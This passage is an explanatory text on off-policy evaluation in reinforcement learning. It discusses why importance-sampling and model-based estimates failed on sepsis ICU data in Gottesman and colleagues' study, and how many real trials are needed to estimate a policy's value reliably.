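The score identifies the error only if the second term doesn't cancel the first. In an earlier example, A leads to B, B leads to itself, all true values are zero and γ is 0.9. Suppose a candidate assigns w to A and 2w to B. The quantity being averaged is then −0.8w² at A and 0.4w² at B. If one-third of the data come from A, the average is zero for every w, so the method can't distinguish a badly wrong candidate from the truth, even though both states are well represented in the data.

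van der Laan and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call coercivity. They also offer a version that doesn't need it, which weights the data by the policy's occupancy. For a process that starts in A, that occupancy is 10% at A and 90% at B, and the average becomes 0.28w², which is zero only for the right candidate. But this version needs an estimate of the density ratio, which brings back the coverage problem. An older tournament method avoids weighting, but its guarantee deteriorates when candidates are nearly the same, as often happens with similar settings of one algorithm.

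### The sepsis policies

Gottesman and colleagues examined how these problems affect real hospital data, using records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Earlier researchers had used similar data to learn policies that recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Every four hours, a policy chose among 25 dose combinations. At the end of the stay, the reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise.

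Gottesman and colleagues learned a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the remaining 3,855, repeating this for 50 random splits. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended, and all the others had a weight of zero. The 25 were also unrepresentative, since they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Gottesman and colleagues call the number of patients with non-zero weights the effective sample size. The formula (Σw)²/Σw² can't exceed this number, so its result would average at most 25.

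Even a policy that always took the physicians' most common action for the patient's state matched only 167 patients, or about 4%. No deterministic policy can be closer to the physicians' behavior, so the low number comes mostly from requiring an exact match over a whole stay and only partly from unusual recommendations.

The estimates were correspondingly unreliable. Ordinary importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A weighted doubly robust estimator ranked the learned policy above the physicians, but weighted importance sampling without a model didn't support this and ranked a policy of never treating anyone best. Only patients who had received neither treatment had any weight under that policy, and they were less ill to begin with. The data contained almost no untreated patients with severe sepsis, and dividing by the sum of the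 weights hid this gap.

A model fitted to the data was too optimistic. With 21% mortality, a discount factor of 0.95 and an average of 13 intervals, the physicians' policy has a value of about

0.95^13 × (79 − 21) = 30.

A value of about 50 would already mean no patient died. The model's estimate for the learned policy was around 70, which would require no deaths and stays about half as long.

Some researchers had used a simpler check, plotting mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, which seemed to support the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve for policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients received larger doses, so mortality rose with the dose whatever the policy recommended.

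Later work didn't settle the question. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) also develops sepsis treatment policies but avoids off-policy evaluation. It argues that clinicians' action probabilities are unknown and that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could receive a misleadingly high score. It bases this argument partly on earlier research and does not test it anew.

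Another approach is to build a simulator from the records. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combines physiological equations with neural networks fitted to hospital data, including sepsis records, and evaluates policies by running them on simulated patients, which makes comparisons between algorithms repeatable. But a simulator fitted to records has to extrapolate when a policy chooses treatments that clinicians rarely gave, so good simulated results don't show that the real patient records cover the policy's treatments.

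### Running the policy

Trials of the policy itself avoid the coverage problem. If each trial has a return between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent trials needed to estimate the policy's value to within ε with probability at least 1−δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689/0.005, or 738 trials. The number doesn't depend on C_π, the horizon or the number of states, so it is the same whatever the demonstrations cover. An error of 0.01 at the same confidence takes 18,445 trials. The analyst must fix the policy before the trials begin. Testing ten policies with an error of 0.05 and joint confidence of 95% takes 1,199 trials for each policy.

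The trials have to measure the true outcome. If the taxi company scores them with its inferred reward, it will learn only the policy's value under that reward. A poor result also doesn't show what went wrong. In discussing off-policy evaluation, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that judging a learned reward by the policy it produces mixes errors in the reward with errors in policy learning, and the same applies to trials.

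The trials must also resemble the intended use. A few taxis might do well on the side street over 738 trips, but a whole fleet sent there would cause a jam.

When a full trial is too costly, the company can randomize a small part of normal operations. Suppose the drivers always go straight at one junction. On 10% of trips, software chooses at random between going straight and turning, and the driver follows its choice. About 5% of trips then include the turn, so 14,760 trips should provide about 738 examples. The software's choice doesn't depend on traffic, so the trips with the turn include jammed and clear days in their usual proportions, even if the log omits traffic. The same log can help evaluate other policies that change only this junction. It is much less useful for policies that change 20 junctions, because even if the software randomized each one separately in this way, the chance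 of a trip with all 20 new turns would be 0.05^20.

Off-policy evaluation can still help in choosing what to try. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes using it to plan experiments whose design changes as results come in. For medicine, Gottesman and colleagues recommend limiting policies to treatments clinicians have used and to small changes from current practice, and having experts review the policies' recommendations. They also suggest that policies offer several acceptable treatments instead of one, so that more patient records match the policy and clinicians can use their own judgment.

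Some policies may be too dangerous to try even on a small scale, and trials alone cannot easily rule out rare harms. If 738 trials pass without a serious accident, the rate of serious accidents could still be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a serious accident.
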